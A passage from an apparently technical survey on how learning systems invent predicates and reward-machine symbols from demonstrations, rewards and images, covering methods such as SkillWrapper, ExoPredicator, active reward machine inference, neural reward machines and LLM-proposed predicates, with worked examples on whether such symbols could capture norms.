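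The perfect score in the last row means little, because that version found almost no plans at all. The most informative comparison is with the version in which GPT-5 invents predicates from all the images at once. It collects data and learns operators the same way as SkillWrapper, so the large gap comes from SkillWrapper asking for predicates only when two attempts clash and then testing them. On a real two-armed robot, SkillWrapper overtook every compared method that wasn't given expert knowledge within five rounds of learning.

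Most of the predicates came from the first situation, in which the model wrongly predicts that a skill will succeed. Yang and colleagues explain that a skill's effect usually matters only if another skill depends on it. The second situation was needed for skills at the end of a task. For example, nothing in their setup depended on the robot having spread peanut butter, so without the second situation the system would have had no predicate for whether the peanut butter had been spread.

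### Changes the robot does not make itself

All these methods assume that the world changes only when the robot acts, but a kettle under a running tap fills while the robot does something else. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds such changes to the model as *causal processes*. Each process has a condition that starts it, a condition that must continue to hold, an effect, a strength, and a probability distribution for the delay. In the kettle example, the process starts when the kettle is under a running tap, and the effect is that the kettle is full some time later. The planner can include a waiting step that ends when some predicate changes.

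ExoPredicator starts with the robot's skills, their known effects, a few basic predicates such as whether the robot is holding something, and one or two demonstrations. A language model proposes new predicates as short Python programs that put questions about the image to a vision-language model. The system then adds predicates one at a time, as long as this increases

log p(recordings | processes) + log p(processes) + log p(predicates)

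The first term measures how well the processes predict what happened and when. The other two favour simple processes and few predicates. To find the processes, the system cuts its recordings wherever a predicate changes and groups the pieces by what changed. A language model suggests possible causes for each group, and the system keeps the one with the best score. Repeating this for every set of predicates would take too long, so the system learns the processes once with all the proposed predicates and reuses them.

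This objective rewards prediction, like the one that performed badly in Silver and colleagues' tower task. One difference is that ExoPredicator also learns from plans that go wrong. In one example, the robot's first plan spills water, so the system adds that episode to its data and revises its model, and the next plan works. Liang and colleagues report that the system outperformed a range of baselines in five simulated tabletop environments, on new tasks with more objects and more complicated goals.

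### Useful for planning, but not always what it seems

Some of the predicates in Silver and colleagues' appendix show that a predicate can be useful for planning without matching the ordinary meaning of the concept it stands for. In one run of the tower task, the predicate that serves as `Holding` is true of a block whose height is above 0.875. The recorded features directly indicate whether the robot has grasped the block, but height worked as well in these tasks. A block near the top of a tall enough tower would count as held. In the painting task, one predicate is true whenever an object's y-coordinate is at most −0.306. In the operators, it becomes false when the robot puts the object in the box or on the shelf, so it stands for "not yet put away", but only while the furniture stays where it is.

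The search algorithm also influences which predicates the learner invents. Planners use a heuristic, a formula that estimates how many steps remain. When Silver and colleagues switched to a heuristic that is usually a poor match for their search method, planning took about 122 search nodes per tower task with the invented predicates, compared with 3,883 with the hand-designed ones. The learner had replaced the standard predicate `Clear`, which means that a block has nothing on it and is not in the robot's hand, with `NothingAbove` and `NotOnAnyBlock`. With these two predicates, the heuristic no longer underestimated the remaining steps at the points where those underestimates had misled the search. On a puzzle with 17 blocks, planning took 30 seconds instead of 560.

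An invented predicate can even cause a planner to treat a habit from the demonstrations as a physical limit. In the task of placing blocks on targets, the learner invented "this block is not on any target" and made it a precondition for picking a block up. The robot can physically pick up a block that is on a target, but it never needed to in the demonstrations. The extra precondition cut planning time to about a seventh of the time with hand-designed predicates, but it would also prevent the planner from moving a block from one target to another.

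For norms, the more serious problem is that these methods can miss distinctions that do not affect whether a plan works. The hospital robot from the earlier example needs the proposition *curtain closed*, but a closed curtain does not stop it from entering a room and delivering supplies. The curtain does not affect any initiation set, so the construction of Konidaris and colleagues would not produce a symbol for it. SkillWrapper would record 40 successful visits, with no failure for a new predicate to explain. The curtain might help ExoPredicator predict when staff object, but only if ExoPredicator already had a predicate for objections.

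Silver and colleagues' method could learn a predicate for whether the curtain is open, if the demonstrations recorded the curtain's state and the demonstrators always waited for staff to open it. Plans that ignored the curtain would then be one step shorter than the demonstrations, so adding the predicate would improve the score. But the resulting operator would list an open curtain as a precondition for entering, just as it would an unlocked door. The planner would therefore treat entering with the curtain closed as impossible, whereas a norm forbids actions that the robot is able to take.

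## Recovering a reward machine and its labels from behaviour

A reward machine permits every action and only determines the reward, so it can represent a robot that enters despite a closed curtain, which a planner that treats the curtain like a locked door cannot. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with traffic rules. On an ordinary road, a car must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection, and on a priority road it must not stop. At the end of the drive, it gets a reward of 1 if it has reached its destination without breaking a rule. The reward machine for these rules has four nodes: driving on a priority road, driving on an ordinary road, standing on an ordinary road, and having broken a rule.

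Xu and colleagues' program learns such a machine while the car learns to drive. It reached the best possible behaviour within 100,000 training steps, while two standard methods earned almost no reward after up to two million. The program looks for the smallest machine that fits the recorded labels and rewards. This problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. The program uses a SAT solver, which searches for values of true/false variables that satisfy a list of constraints.

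However, like most such programs, this one relies on a perfect detector for propositions such as "on a priority road". *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) also starts from a fixed vocabulary and labelled demonstrations. A few methods also recover the propositions.

### What an expert's moves reveal

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay's *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* gives the learner the least information. The learner observes no rewards, labels or nodes. Its main input is a *history policy*, which gives the probability that an expert takes each action, given the current state and the sequence of states before it. It also has a model of how actions change the state, and an upper limit u_max on the number of nodes. It must find the machine's transition function and the labelling function. Each state has exactly one label, which stands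 for everything relevant that is true there.

The expert chooses its actions using only the current state and the current node. So if it acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. In the coffee run described earlier, the agent moves left from cell (4,6) on its first visit, later visits cell (3,6), and then moves down from (4,6) on its second visit. Someone who saw only the cells and the moves, and knew nothing about coffee, could conclude that the machine is in a different node on the second visit.

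The same two moves also show that (3,6) and (4,6) have different labels, if we assume that once a label has moved the machine to a node, repeating that label leaves it there. This assumption suits the many tasks in which it does not matter how long a label lasts. If the two cells had the same label, the machine would have read it once before the agent's first move and three times before the move down, so it would have been in the same node both times, but the nodes differ.

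If the expert acts differently after two histories, we can infer that the histories lead to different nodes, but if the expert acts the same way, they may lead to the same node or to two nodes in which the expert happens to behave alike.

### From moves to a satisfiability problem

Shehab and colleagues turn these inferences into a problem for a SAT solver. One group of variables describes the machine: b(i,p,j) is true if label p takes it from node i to node j. The other describes the labelling function: ℓ(k,p) is true if state k has label p. The constraints are:

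- Each node and label together have exactly one next node.
- Each state has exactly one label.
- State 1 has label 1, which rules out some solutions that differ only in the names of the labels.
- Two histories end in different nodes if the expert acts differently after them in the same state. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example.
- Optionally, repeating a label has no further effect.

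To express the constraint on negative examples, the program has to calculate where a history ends. It builds a matrix Mₖ for each state k, with a 1 in row j and column i if entering state k takes the machine from node i to node j. The final node after a history k₁, k₂, …, kₜ is then the position of the 1 in the vector

v = Mₖₜ · … · Mₖ₂ · Mₖ₁ · (1, 0, …, 0)ᵀ

In the coffee task, with just the nodes u₀ and u₁, an ordinary cell leaves the node unchanged and the coffee cell leads to u₁ from either node:

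```
M_ordinary = | 1 0 |      M_coffee = | 0 0 |
             | 0 1 |                 | 1 1 |
```

On the agent's first visit to (4,6), v is (1, 0). On the second, after an ordinary cell, the coffee cell and an ordinary cell, v is (0, 1). The vectors differ, so this machine and labelling satisfy the constraint.

The histories can be arbitrarily long, so the learner needs a limit on the lengths it checks. Shehab and colleagues prove that checking histories of up to |S|·u_max² states is enough, where |S| is the number of states. A solution that satisfies the constraints for these histories also satisfies them for all longer ones.

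The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a candidate machine passes every test up to that length but fails on a longer pair: the expert acts differently after the two histories, but the candidate puts them in the same node. Running the true machine and the candidate side by side along either history gives a state, a true node and a candidate node at each step. There are at most |S|·u_max² such combinations, so a longer history must repeat one. Cutting out everything between the two occurrences gives a shorter history that ends in the same state and the same two nodes. Repeating such cuts brings both histories within the limit. Because their final states and nodes are unchanged, the expert still acts differently after the two histories and the candidate still puts them in the same node. The candidate therefore fails a test within the limit, which contradicts the assumption.

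The resulting machine has no rewards. Existing methods can find rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal in a separate step. The same team's earlier paper, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), also recovered machines from behaviour, but it gave the learner the labels.

### The patrol task

The main test is a four-by-four grid divided into rooms A, B, C and D. The expert patrols the rooms in that order and sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. The true reward machine has four nodes. Ignoring the optional constraint, there are 4³¹ (about 4.6 billion billion) ways to choose the transitions and the labels of the other 15 cells.

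By the theorem, histories of 16·4² = 256 cells are enough, though in practice nine cells were enough. The solver returned 36 solutions, all of which describe the true machine and the true rooms under different names. The starting node and the first cell's label are fixed, but the other three nodes can swap names in 3! = 6 ways, and so can the other three labels, which gives 6 × 6 = 36. The method worked equally well when the rooms had irregular shapes.

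Stopping so far below the bound is safe here because the true machine satisfies every constraint at every depth. Once the remaining solutions differ only in names, they must all be the true machine. This reasoning depends on allowing the right number of labels. Shehab and colleagues note that one can always allow as many labels as there are states, but the solver could then give each of the 16 cells its own label. The resulting machine could still match the expert's behaviour without containing any concept of a room. Limiting the labels to four forces the solver to group the cells.

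In a second task, the expert repeatedly carries goods from a pickup cell to a drop-off cell while avoiding a danger zone of four cells. Histories of length nine left 12 solutions, again differing only in names. Each had separate labels for the pickup cell, the drop-off cell and the danger zone, and one label for everything else. The robot sometimes slips, so some histories pass through the danger zone. The solver could separate those cells from ordinary ones only because the expert behaves differently after entering them.

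### Asking about fewer histories

The number of histories grows exponentially with their length. For the patrol task, there are 382,000 histories of up to nine cells, and they form 414 million negative examples. Shehab and colleagues therefore built a version that starts with short histories and then chooses which longer ones to ask about. In the patrol task it starts at length six, which leaves 1,152 solutions. Each round then has these steps:

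1. Sample 100 or 200 of the remaining solutions.
2. For each sampled solution, look for pairs of longer histories that end in the same cell and, according to that solution, in the same node.
3. Score each pair by how evenly it divides the sample. The score is the number of solutions that give the two histories the same node or the number that give them different nodes, whichever is smaller.
4. Ask how the expert would act after each of the 250 pairs with the highest scores.
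5. Add a constraint for each pair after which the expert acts differently, and solve again.

A pair of histories that divides 200 sampled solutions evenly scores 100. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, this eliminates half the sample. Acting the same way eliminates nothing, because different nodes can lead to the same action.

With samples of 200, the program reached the correct 36 solutions by length 13 in 29 of 30 trials, and with samples of 100 it did so in 25. Asking about random pairs still left 378 solutions on average. The two approaches had these costs:

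| | All histories | Selected histories |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length | 9 | 13 |
| Histories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 0.292 million |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Time to find them | 27 s | 1,128 s |
| Solver time | 7,159 s | 2,417 s |
| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

The selective version reduces memory use much more than running time. The exhaustive version stored all 414 million negative examples but gave the solver only 5,000 random ones for each final cell, so the solver never processed the full set. In the selective version, the initial problem at length six took 2,350 seconds of solver time, and all later rounds together took only 67. Most of the remaining running time was spent finding good questions.

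In the warehouse task, the program started with histories of length three. It had more than 150,000 solutions at that point and kept 10,000 of them. With samples of 100, it found the correct set by length 12 in all 15 trials. With random questions, it had made almost no progress by length 20.

This version needs an expert that can answer questions about situations the learner chooses. A log of past behaviour may not contain the histories the learner needs.

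### Regions inferred from detours

A robot arm or a drone moves through continuous space, which has no finite list of cells to label as a grid does. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, learn a temporal-logic formula together with the region of space in which each proposition is true. The user supplies the number of propositions and the shape of the regions, such as boxes. The data are a few successful demonstrations, with no examples of what not to do.

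To make up for this, the method assumes that the demonstrator avoids needless effort. If a robot takes a bent path to its goal when a straight one would take less effort, the bend must be due to some rule. The method finds the regions using standard mathematical conditions that hold when no small change to a path reduces its effort without breaking a constraint. To find the formula, it proposes a candidate and has a planner look for a path that satisfies the candidate but takes clearly less effort than the demonstration. If such a path exists, the candidate must be missing a requirement, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken an easier path. The method adds the planner's path as an example of a violation and proposes another formula.

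The method can therefore detect a rule only where obeying it takes extra effort. In one test, a simulated robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, and then its goal. On one floor plan, the most efficient path was the same with or without the rule "coffee machine before goal", and the learned formula omitted that rule. Adding a demonstration on a second floor plan, where the robot had to double back to the coffee machine, was enough to recover it. Similarly, the method can't detect a norm if following it takes no extra effort in any of the demonstrations.

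Chou and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated drone that had to visit three target regions and avoid a building. The method took 44 minutes to learn the regions, the formula and the demonstrator's cost weights together. With one demonstration, it swapped the symbols for the building and one of the targets. Anyone who read the formula with the intended names would have thought the drone had to fly into the building. With two or more demonstrations, the method assigned the symbols correctly.

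In a test with a robot arm that prepares a drink, the method found the correct formula in three rounds of about 30 minutes each. It ignored an irrelevant region that both demonstrations passed through. The method started with estimates of the regions that were close to the true ones, of the kind a vision system might provide, so it did not learn the regions from scratch.

One of the team's theorems is useful for inspecting a learned proposition. If the formula and the cost are known, the method can find points that lie inside the proposition's region under every explanation that fits the demonstrations, and points that lie outside it under all of them. The demonstrations don't determine where the remaining points belong, so an inspector would know to ask a person about those.

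### Hidden triggers

If the learner can observe rewards, it does not need an expert. In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) start from an agent's states, actions and rewards, with no propositions. They look for reward conflicts, in which the same move earns different rewards on different occasions. In the coffee task, stepping into the office sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0, so the reward machine needs another node.

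Hyde and Santos use integer linear programming, which optimises whole-number variables under linear constraints, to assign a node to every step of the recorded runs. Each run must begin in the starting node, and each step must begin in the node where the previous one ended. The same move from the same node must always lead to the same next node and earn the same reward. Among the smallest machines that fit, the solver selects one with the fewest *hidden triggers*, which are moves that change the node. Integer linear programming is also usually abbreviated ILP, but it is unrelated to inductive logic programming.

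With few runs, the solver can easily choose the wrong trigger. If every successful run also passed a certain plant, passing the plant fits the rewards as well as getting the coffee does. The agent therefore acts on its current machine, and whenever a reward conflicts with that machine, the program adds the run to the data and solves again. Hyde and Santos report that performance varied widely early in training, which they attribute to wrong triggers. The agent quickly found evidence against these early machines because they were so poor.

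The agent learned to act optimally on all four tasks in the office grid. For a patrol of four rooms, the method found the correct four nodes, but the solver took about 12,000 seconds in total. When the agent had to bring both coffee and mail in either order, the learned machine sometimes included only one order. This did not affect the agent's score, but the machine would be wrong as a statement of what is allowed, because it would leave out the other, equally acceptable order.

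Rewards along the way made learning much faster. In a simulated kitchen, the agent had to cook, eat and leave, and cooking for longer gave a better meal. The solver took 4.4 seconds when each step had its own reward, and 1,103 seconds when the agent received the whole reward on leaving. In a version that added washing up, the solver took 154 seconds with a reward for each step, but with a single final reward it still had no stable solution after more than 100,000 seconds. For norms, this suggests that people should object when a violation happens, rather than give one verdict at the end of each day.

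### Conditions written over the observation

A hidden trigger is a particular move in a particular place. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, replace labels with formulas over the numbers the agent observes. A transition in their machine might have the condition

x ≥ 2 ∧ x < 3

where x is the agent's horizontal position. Such a condition, called a guard, is a defined predicate over raw measurements.

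The user either lists the possible guards or, in the other version of the method, supplies a template whose numbers the solver fills in. Krug and Neider's template is a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each observed quantity, and they also allow its negation. As in Verginis and colleagues' method, the learner looks for the smallest machine that fits all the runs earlier machines got wrong. Two boxes could overlap and leave the next node undetermined, so each guard requires its own template to hold and the node's other templates to fail.

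The test task was to visit two inner offices in order and return to the start, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10. On a grid, the learned machine gave the same rewards as the true one in every possible run. In a continuous version of the office, 15 units wide, the learned machine had the right structure, but the edges of one box were off by up to about 0.002 units. The agents still performed well, though not optimally. Agents that had the true machine from the start were not optimal either, so the errors in the boxes cannot be the only cause.

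In the template version, the user chooses the kind of template and the number of guards per node, although Krug and Neider describe it as needing only the states and rewards that any environment provides. These choices determine which concepts the learner can express. A box suits a rectangular office described by coordinates. With camera images, a box would limit the brightness of individual pixels, which could not describe a sleeping patient. The learner also fits separate boxes for each node, so a place that matters at two stages of a task gets two definitions, which may differ slightly.

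Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, accept images by training a neural network with gradient descent instead.

### Small worlds, exact policies and symbols without names

Shehab and colleagues describe their work as a foundation rather than a complete practical solution. Their worlds have 16 cells. With 10,000 cells and four nodes, the theoretical bound on history length would rise from 256 to 160,000. In the warehouse task, using all histories of length greater than ten was already infeasible. Like MRC's lists of members, the labelling function does not extend to new cases, such as a cell in another building, because it is a table with one entry per cell.

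The method also assumes that the learner has the expert's exact probabilities. Suppose the expert moves left 70% of the time after each of two histories that lead to the same node. In 100 observations of each, it might move left 68 times after one and 73 times after the other. If the program treated these frequencies as exact, it would record a negative example and exclude the true machine. Shehab and colleagues suggest accounting for such errors statistically, as their earlier work did for known labels.

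Even perfect data would not reduce the 36 patrol solutions to one, because renaming a label has no effect on behaviour. Someone has to look at the cells with label 3 and decide what to call them. They may form a single room, but they may also be the cold part of the building, and the patrol does not show which the expert has in mind.

The method would produce no label for many norms. Suppose the hospital robot's state records whether the curtain is closed, and the expert never enters while it is. The expert's behaviour then depends only on the current state. No two histories lead to different actions in the same state, so there are no negative examples, and a machine with one node and one label fits all the behaviour. But if the expert sometimes entered by mistake while the curtain was closed and then had to report it at the nurses' station, its later behaviour would depend on whether it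 had done so, and the solver would need a separate label for that event.

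## Learning reward machine symbols by gradient descent

Constraint solvers can recover a reward machine exactly, but only in small worlds and from error-free data. Neural networks can handle camera images and tolerate some errors in the data. They learn by gradient descent, in which a program measures the error in the network's output and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This does not work on an ordinary reward machine, because the machine is always in exactly one node. A small change in a weight usually has no effect, and occasionally it sends the machine to a different node. Giving each node a probability solves this problem.

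### An automaton made of probabilities

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, built a machine of this kind. They assume that every observation has exactly one *symbol*, such as "coffee" or "nothing here". At each time t, the machine calculates:

pₜ = g(sₜ)

qₜ = Σᵢ pₜ[i] · (qₜ₋₁ Tᵢ)

rₜ = qₜ R

- g is the *grounder*, a neural network that replaces the labelling function. It takes the observation sₜ and outputs a probability for each symbol.
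- qₜ is a row of probabilities, one for each node.
- Tᵢ is the transition matrix for symbol i. It has a 1 in row j and column k if the symbol takes the machine from node j to node k. (In the matrices for the constraint solver, the columns stood for the current node.)
- R gives the reward for each node, and rₜ is the resulting probability of each possible reward. The reward here depends on the node the machine reaches.

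Suppose the machine has two nodes, u₀ (no coffee yet) and u₁ (has coffee), and two symbols:

```
T_nothing = | 1 0 |      T_coffee = | 0 1 |
            | 0 1 |                 | 0 1 |
```

Before the next observation, the node probabilities are (0.9, 0.1). The grounder then gives a new image a probability of 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for nothing. If the symbol is "nothing", the node probabilities stay at (0.9, 0.1). If it is "coffee", they become (0, 1). The update averages the two results, weighted by the symbols' probabilities:

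q = 0.3 · (0.9, 0.1) + 0.7 · (0, 1) = (0.27, 0.73)

If u₁ gives a reward of 1 and u₀ gives 0, the machine predicts a reward of 1 with probability 0.73. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the machine gave to the reward the agent received. If that reward is 1, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. Raising the image's coffee probability from 0.7 to 0.8 would raise the prediction to 0.82 and lower the loss to about 0.20, so gradient descent adjusts the grounder to raise the coffee probability. If the reward were 0, gradient descent would adjust the grounder to lower it.

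The grounder can therefore learn to recognise coffee without labelled images. It also learns from delayed rewards. The 0.1 for u₁ came from earlier images, so an error in the current prediction changes how the grounder classifies those images too.

### When the designer supplies the machine

Umili and colleagues gave the agent the reward machine for its task but no way to recognise the items the machine refers to. The agent moves around a small Minecraft-inspired grid that contains a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. These four items and "empty cell" are the five symbols. In the *map* environment the agent observes only its coordinates, and in the *image* environment it observes a 64×64-pixel picture of the grid.

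The eight temporal-logic tasks fall into two classes. Tasks in the first class require the agent to visit certain items, sometimes in a set order. Tasks in the second class also have a clause of the form G ¬c, "always avoid c".

The grounder starts with random weights, so the node probabilities are wrong at first. The agent still uses them, together with its observation, to choose actions. Each run lasts 10,000 episodes, and the grounder trains on the recorded observations and rewards after every 120.

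Umili and colleagues compared this agent with two others over five runs per task. One used a recurrent neural network, which stores its memory of past observations as a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. The other used an ordinary reward machine with perfect labels. The neural reward machine agent earned almost as much reward as the agent with perfect labels, especially in the map environment. The recurrent network agent did much worse and often settled early on a poor strategy, particularly on tasks with an "always avoid" clause.

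In this test, however, the items stayed in the same places in every episode, so a grounder could succeed by memorising which picture of the grid goes with which symbol, without learning what a pickaxe looks like.

The grounder also depended on frequent rewards. For example, the machine for visiting the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order has eight nodes, one for each combination of items visited. If only the last node gives a reward, a failed episode gives the grounder nothing to learn from, and a successful one shows only that the final observation was one of the three items. Umili and colleagues instead based the reward on how many steps remain in the machine, which gives four different rewards. The agent then receives feedback when it reaches its first item, though the reward is the same whichever item it is.

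*DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) repeated the test with ten runs and both kinds of reward. With frequent rewards, the earlier results held. When the agent received a reward only for finishing or irreversibly failing a task, all the methods did worse. On tasks without forbidden items, where the maximum score was 100, the machine with perfect labels reached 70 to 80 and then declined. The neural reward machine scored lower, and only slightly better than the recurrent network.

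On tasks with forbidden items, scores ranged from −100 to 100, and agents using either kind of reward machine ended at about 0. They had learned to avoid the forbidden items but did not complete the rest of the task. The team suggests that a forbidden symbol is easier to learn because touching the item immediately brings a negative reward. But an agent that avoided every item would also score 0, so this score alone is not evidence that the grounder could recognise lava.

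Assuming one symbol at a time is a problem when several propositions can be true together. Each combination then needs its own symbol, so n propositions can require 2ⁿ symbols. Umili and colleagues encountered this when they applied the method to staged surveillance videos of two people. They had nine propositions: whether each person was inactive, active, walking or running, and whether the two were close together. Nine propositions have 512 combinations, but each person can do only one of the four things at a time, which leaves 4 × 4 × 2 = 32.

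A three-node machine specified how these activities determine whether the pair are meeting, moving together or doing neither. The network trained on eight videos in which every frame was labelled with the larger event but not the activities. On three new videos it scored 0.85 out of 1 for recognising the larger events, compared with 0.78 for the best purely neural method, each at its best training setting. The test did not measure whether the network's "walking" symbol matched frames in which people were walking.

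### What the temperature does

If the designer supplies the machine, every row of its transition matrices has a single 1. A learner that must find the machine itself starts with arbitrary scores and has to turn them into probabilities. It uses the softmax function with a *temperature* τ between 0 and 1:

probability of node k = exp(xₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/τ)

Suppose two possible next nodes have scores of 2 and 1. The first has a probability of 0.73 at τ = 1, 0.88 at τ = 0.5 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.1. As the temperature τ falls, the probabilistic machine comes closer to an ordinary automaton with one definite next node.

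In *DeepDFA*, an earlier paper with the same short title, Umili and Capobianco (2024) explain why the temperature should fall gradually. A low temperature from the start can prevent the network from learning properly. If the temperature stays high and the probabilities are rounded at the end, the rounded machine may behave differently from the trained one. They start at τ = 1 and multiply τ by 0.999 after each pass through the data. In their experiments, the trained and rounded machines began to agree at about τ = 0.8, which takes a little over 200 passes. A standard algorithm then merges nodes that behave identically.

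In that work the symbols are given, and the program learns an automaton that accepts some strings of symbols and rejects others. On seven small languages that researchers often use for such tests, it found automata with the right number of nodes, even when 1% of the training strings were mislabeled. A constraint solver given the same mislabeled data ran out of memory on five of the languages. On the other two, it returned automata with 12 and 10 nodes where 2 and 3 were enough.

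However, gradient descent needs more nodes to work with than the target automaton has. For a random automaton with 20 nodes and three symbols, Umili and Capobianco got the best results when they allowed at least 70 nodes. Errors in the data can also leave unnecessary nodes in the learned machine. For 30-node automata with three symbols and 1% wrong verdicts, the learned machines classified 98.7% of new strings correctly but averaged 55 nodes. Someone inspecting such a machine would have to read nearly twice as many nodes as the rule requires.

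### Learning the symbols and the machine together

In a neural reward machine, the designer has already put a concept such as "pickaxe" in the vocabulary, and the learner has to find a detector for it. Dewidar and Umili's fully learnable neural reward machine (September 2025) uses the same three equations, but it learns the transition matrices and the reward matrix along with the grounder. Its symbols have no names or assigned roles, so they are invented perceptual predicates.

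The user chooses the number of symbols and the number of nodes. The set of possible rewards comes from experience. The program applies the temperature to the two kinds of matrix and also to the grounder's output, which pushes the grounder towards choosing a single symbol for each observation.

Dewidar and Umili reused the eight tasks and both environments, with five runs for each task. Their method generally earned more reward during training than an agent with a recurrent network. The gap was largest on tasks with an "always avoid" clause, which they too attribute to the immediate penalty for a violation. The results barely changed when they allowed 30 nodes instead of 5, or when they replaced coordinates with images.

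They set the number of symbols to five, the true number, and acknowledge that a designer would often not know it. This helps the learner but does not ensure that the five symbols match the five concepts. In the task "visit the pickaxe and the door", the gem, the lava and an empty cell have no effect on the reward. The reward therefore gives no basis for distinguishing them, and the learner could use the spare symbols to divide empty cells into arbitrary groups.

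The experiments do not show what the learned symbols mean, because they do not test whether any symbol matches one of the designer's. The results are curves of training reward, and the appendix lists only the task formulas and training settings. High reward is weak evidence of a match, because the agent can earn more reward from any summary of its history that helps it choose actions, even if a person would not recognise the concepts in it.

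Dewidar and Umili describe their method as far more explainable than a recurrent network because an automaton is finite and compact. That would be true if a person could identify the automaton's symbols, but they do not show a learned automaton. They also list a single temperature, 0.5, at which scores of 2 and 1 still become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The learned machine might therefore need rounding before anyone could read it as an automaton, and rounding can change its behavior. With 30 nodes and five symbols, it would have up to 150 transitions to check.

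For the hospital robot, this approach has an advantage over *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, which finds no label for the curtain if the expert never enters while it is closed. A fully learnable machine trains on rewards, so if the robot's camera shows the curtain and each objection counts as a negative reward, the machine needs a symbol that separates the 10 visits with objections from the other 30. Again, any other feature found only in those 10 images would work equally well. Forty visits are also very few compared with the 10,000 episodes in each run of the 2024 experiments.

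### One set of symbols for many tasks

Using the same symbols in many tasks can remove some of this ambiguity. In the task "visit the pickaxe and the door in any order", a grounder that swaps the two items still predicts every reward correctly. This swap is a reasoning shortcut. In the task "visit the pickaxe, then the door", the same grounder would predict a reward after the wrong sequence, so a grounder that has to work for both tasks cannot swap the items.

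In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) trained one grounder on 10,000 temporal-logic formulas. A program works out a separate machine for each formula in advance, and all the machines share the grounder. The agent gets a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula, −1 for making it impossible to satisfy, and 0 otherwise. The training data consists mainly of episodes that ended in success or failure. It also includes episodes in which the grounder's symbols implied that the task was over when it was not, since these reveal a mistake.

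As the agent acts, a program uses the grounder's most likely symbol to rewrite the formula to contain only what remains to be done. For example, "egg, then pickaxe, then door, and no lava until then" becomes "pickaxe, then door, and no lava until then" once the grounder detects an egg. The agent chooses its next action based on the image and the remaining formula.

The tests used a seven-by-seven grid with five kinds of item, and a continuous plane with coloured zones. Items and zones changed position in every episode, so memorising the layout did not help. The table compares this method with a 2020 method by Yen-Ling Kuo and co-workers, which also starts without a labelling function, and with an agent that has the true labelling function. Each number is the average reward, which equals the share of successes minus the share of violations. "Longer" and "more" mark tasks that exceed any in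 training.

| Task | Learned symbols | 2020 method | True symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| grid: sequences of items | 1.000 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| grid: longer sequences | 0.999 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| grid: sequences with a forbidden item | 0.990 | 0.031 | 0.992 |
| grid: longer sequences with a forbidden item | 0.767 | −0.016 | 0.745 |
| zones: one sequence | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.999 |
| zones: more sequences at once | 0.930 | 0.138 | 0.983 |
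| zones: one sequence with a forbidden zone | −0.008 | −0.012 | 0.002 |

Pannacci and colleagues also compared the grounder's symbols directly with the true ones. On the grid, the grounder's accuracy levelled off within a million frames, or 5% of the training run, and it learned faster on tasks with a forbidden item. In the environment with zones, its accuracy exceeded 95%, even on the tasks in the last row, which no agent learned to solve, including the agent given the true symbols. A failing agent can still provide good data for the grounder, because every violation is evidence about which zone was forbidden.

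The success with rare rewards is notable because the single-task machines struggled with them. Pannacci and colleagues attribute the success to the variety of tasks, but they report no test with fewer formulas, so it is unclear how many formulas a grounder needs.

A set of norms could provide similar variety. If "do not vacuum while someone is asleep" and "dim the lights when someone is asleep" share a detector, one that responds to darkness might fit one norm but not the other. But someone has to write those norms first, with "asleep" already in the vocabulary. The method has also been shown to work only for five symbols, one at a time, each of which depends on where the agent is. Pannacci and colleagues leave other kinds of symbol to future work, which would include a symbol for a patient asleep on the far side of the room.

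## Language models that propose and name predicates

A fully learnable reward machine only numbers its symbols, and POPPI calls its new predicates `inv1`, `inv2` and so on. A language model can define a predicate and give it a readable name at the same time. An early use of language models was to set up the vocabulary before learning starts. In *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2025), several models read raw text, choose the predicates and translate the text into facts, from which an ordinary ILP system learns rules. In *ADVENT* (July 2026), a model adds predicates later, when the rule learner gets stuck.

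### How ADVENT invents a predicate

The test task is to learn categories of poker hands. The initial vocabulary has three predicates, for which cards are in a hand, the suit of a card and its rank. For each category, such as "one pair", the program takes these steps:

1. *Check the vocabulary.* The program samples a tenth of the examples and picks 1% of the positive ones in that sample as starting points. From each, a quick search looks for a rule that uses variables in place of particular suits and ranks. If every search ends with a rule that covers only its own starting point, the program concludes that a predicate is missing.
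2. *Propose.* A language model receives five positive and two negative examples, together with a pool of predicates and rules from earlier tasks. It writes one or more definitions in Prolog, a logic programming language.
3. *Run.* Prolog tries to load each definition and returns any error message. It then evaluates the predicate on a sample of examples. The model sees the results for positive and negative examples side by side and can revise its proposal, for up to three rounds.
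4. *Check again.* The program repeats the first step with the new predicates. If the check still fails, it records a failure.
5. *Learn.* Aleph, an ILP system, learns the final rules. Useful predicates go into the pool for later tasks.

For "one pair", the model wrote this definition:

```
has_duplicate_rank(Hand) :-
    exist_card(Hand,C1), exist_card(Hand,C2), C1 \= C2,
    rank(C1,R), rank(C2,R).
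```

Aleph then needed only one short rule:

```
one_pair(Hand) :- has_duplicate_rank(Hand).
```

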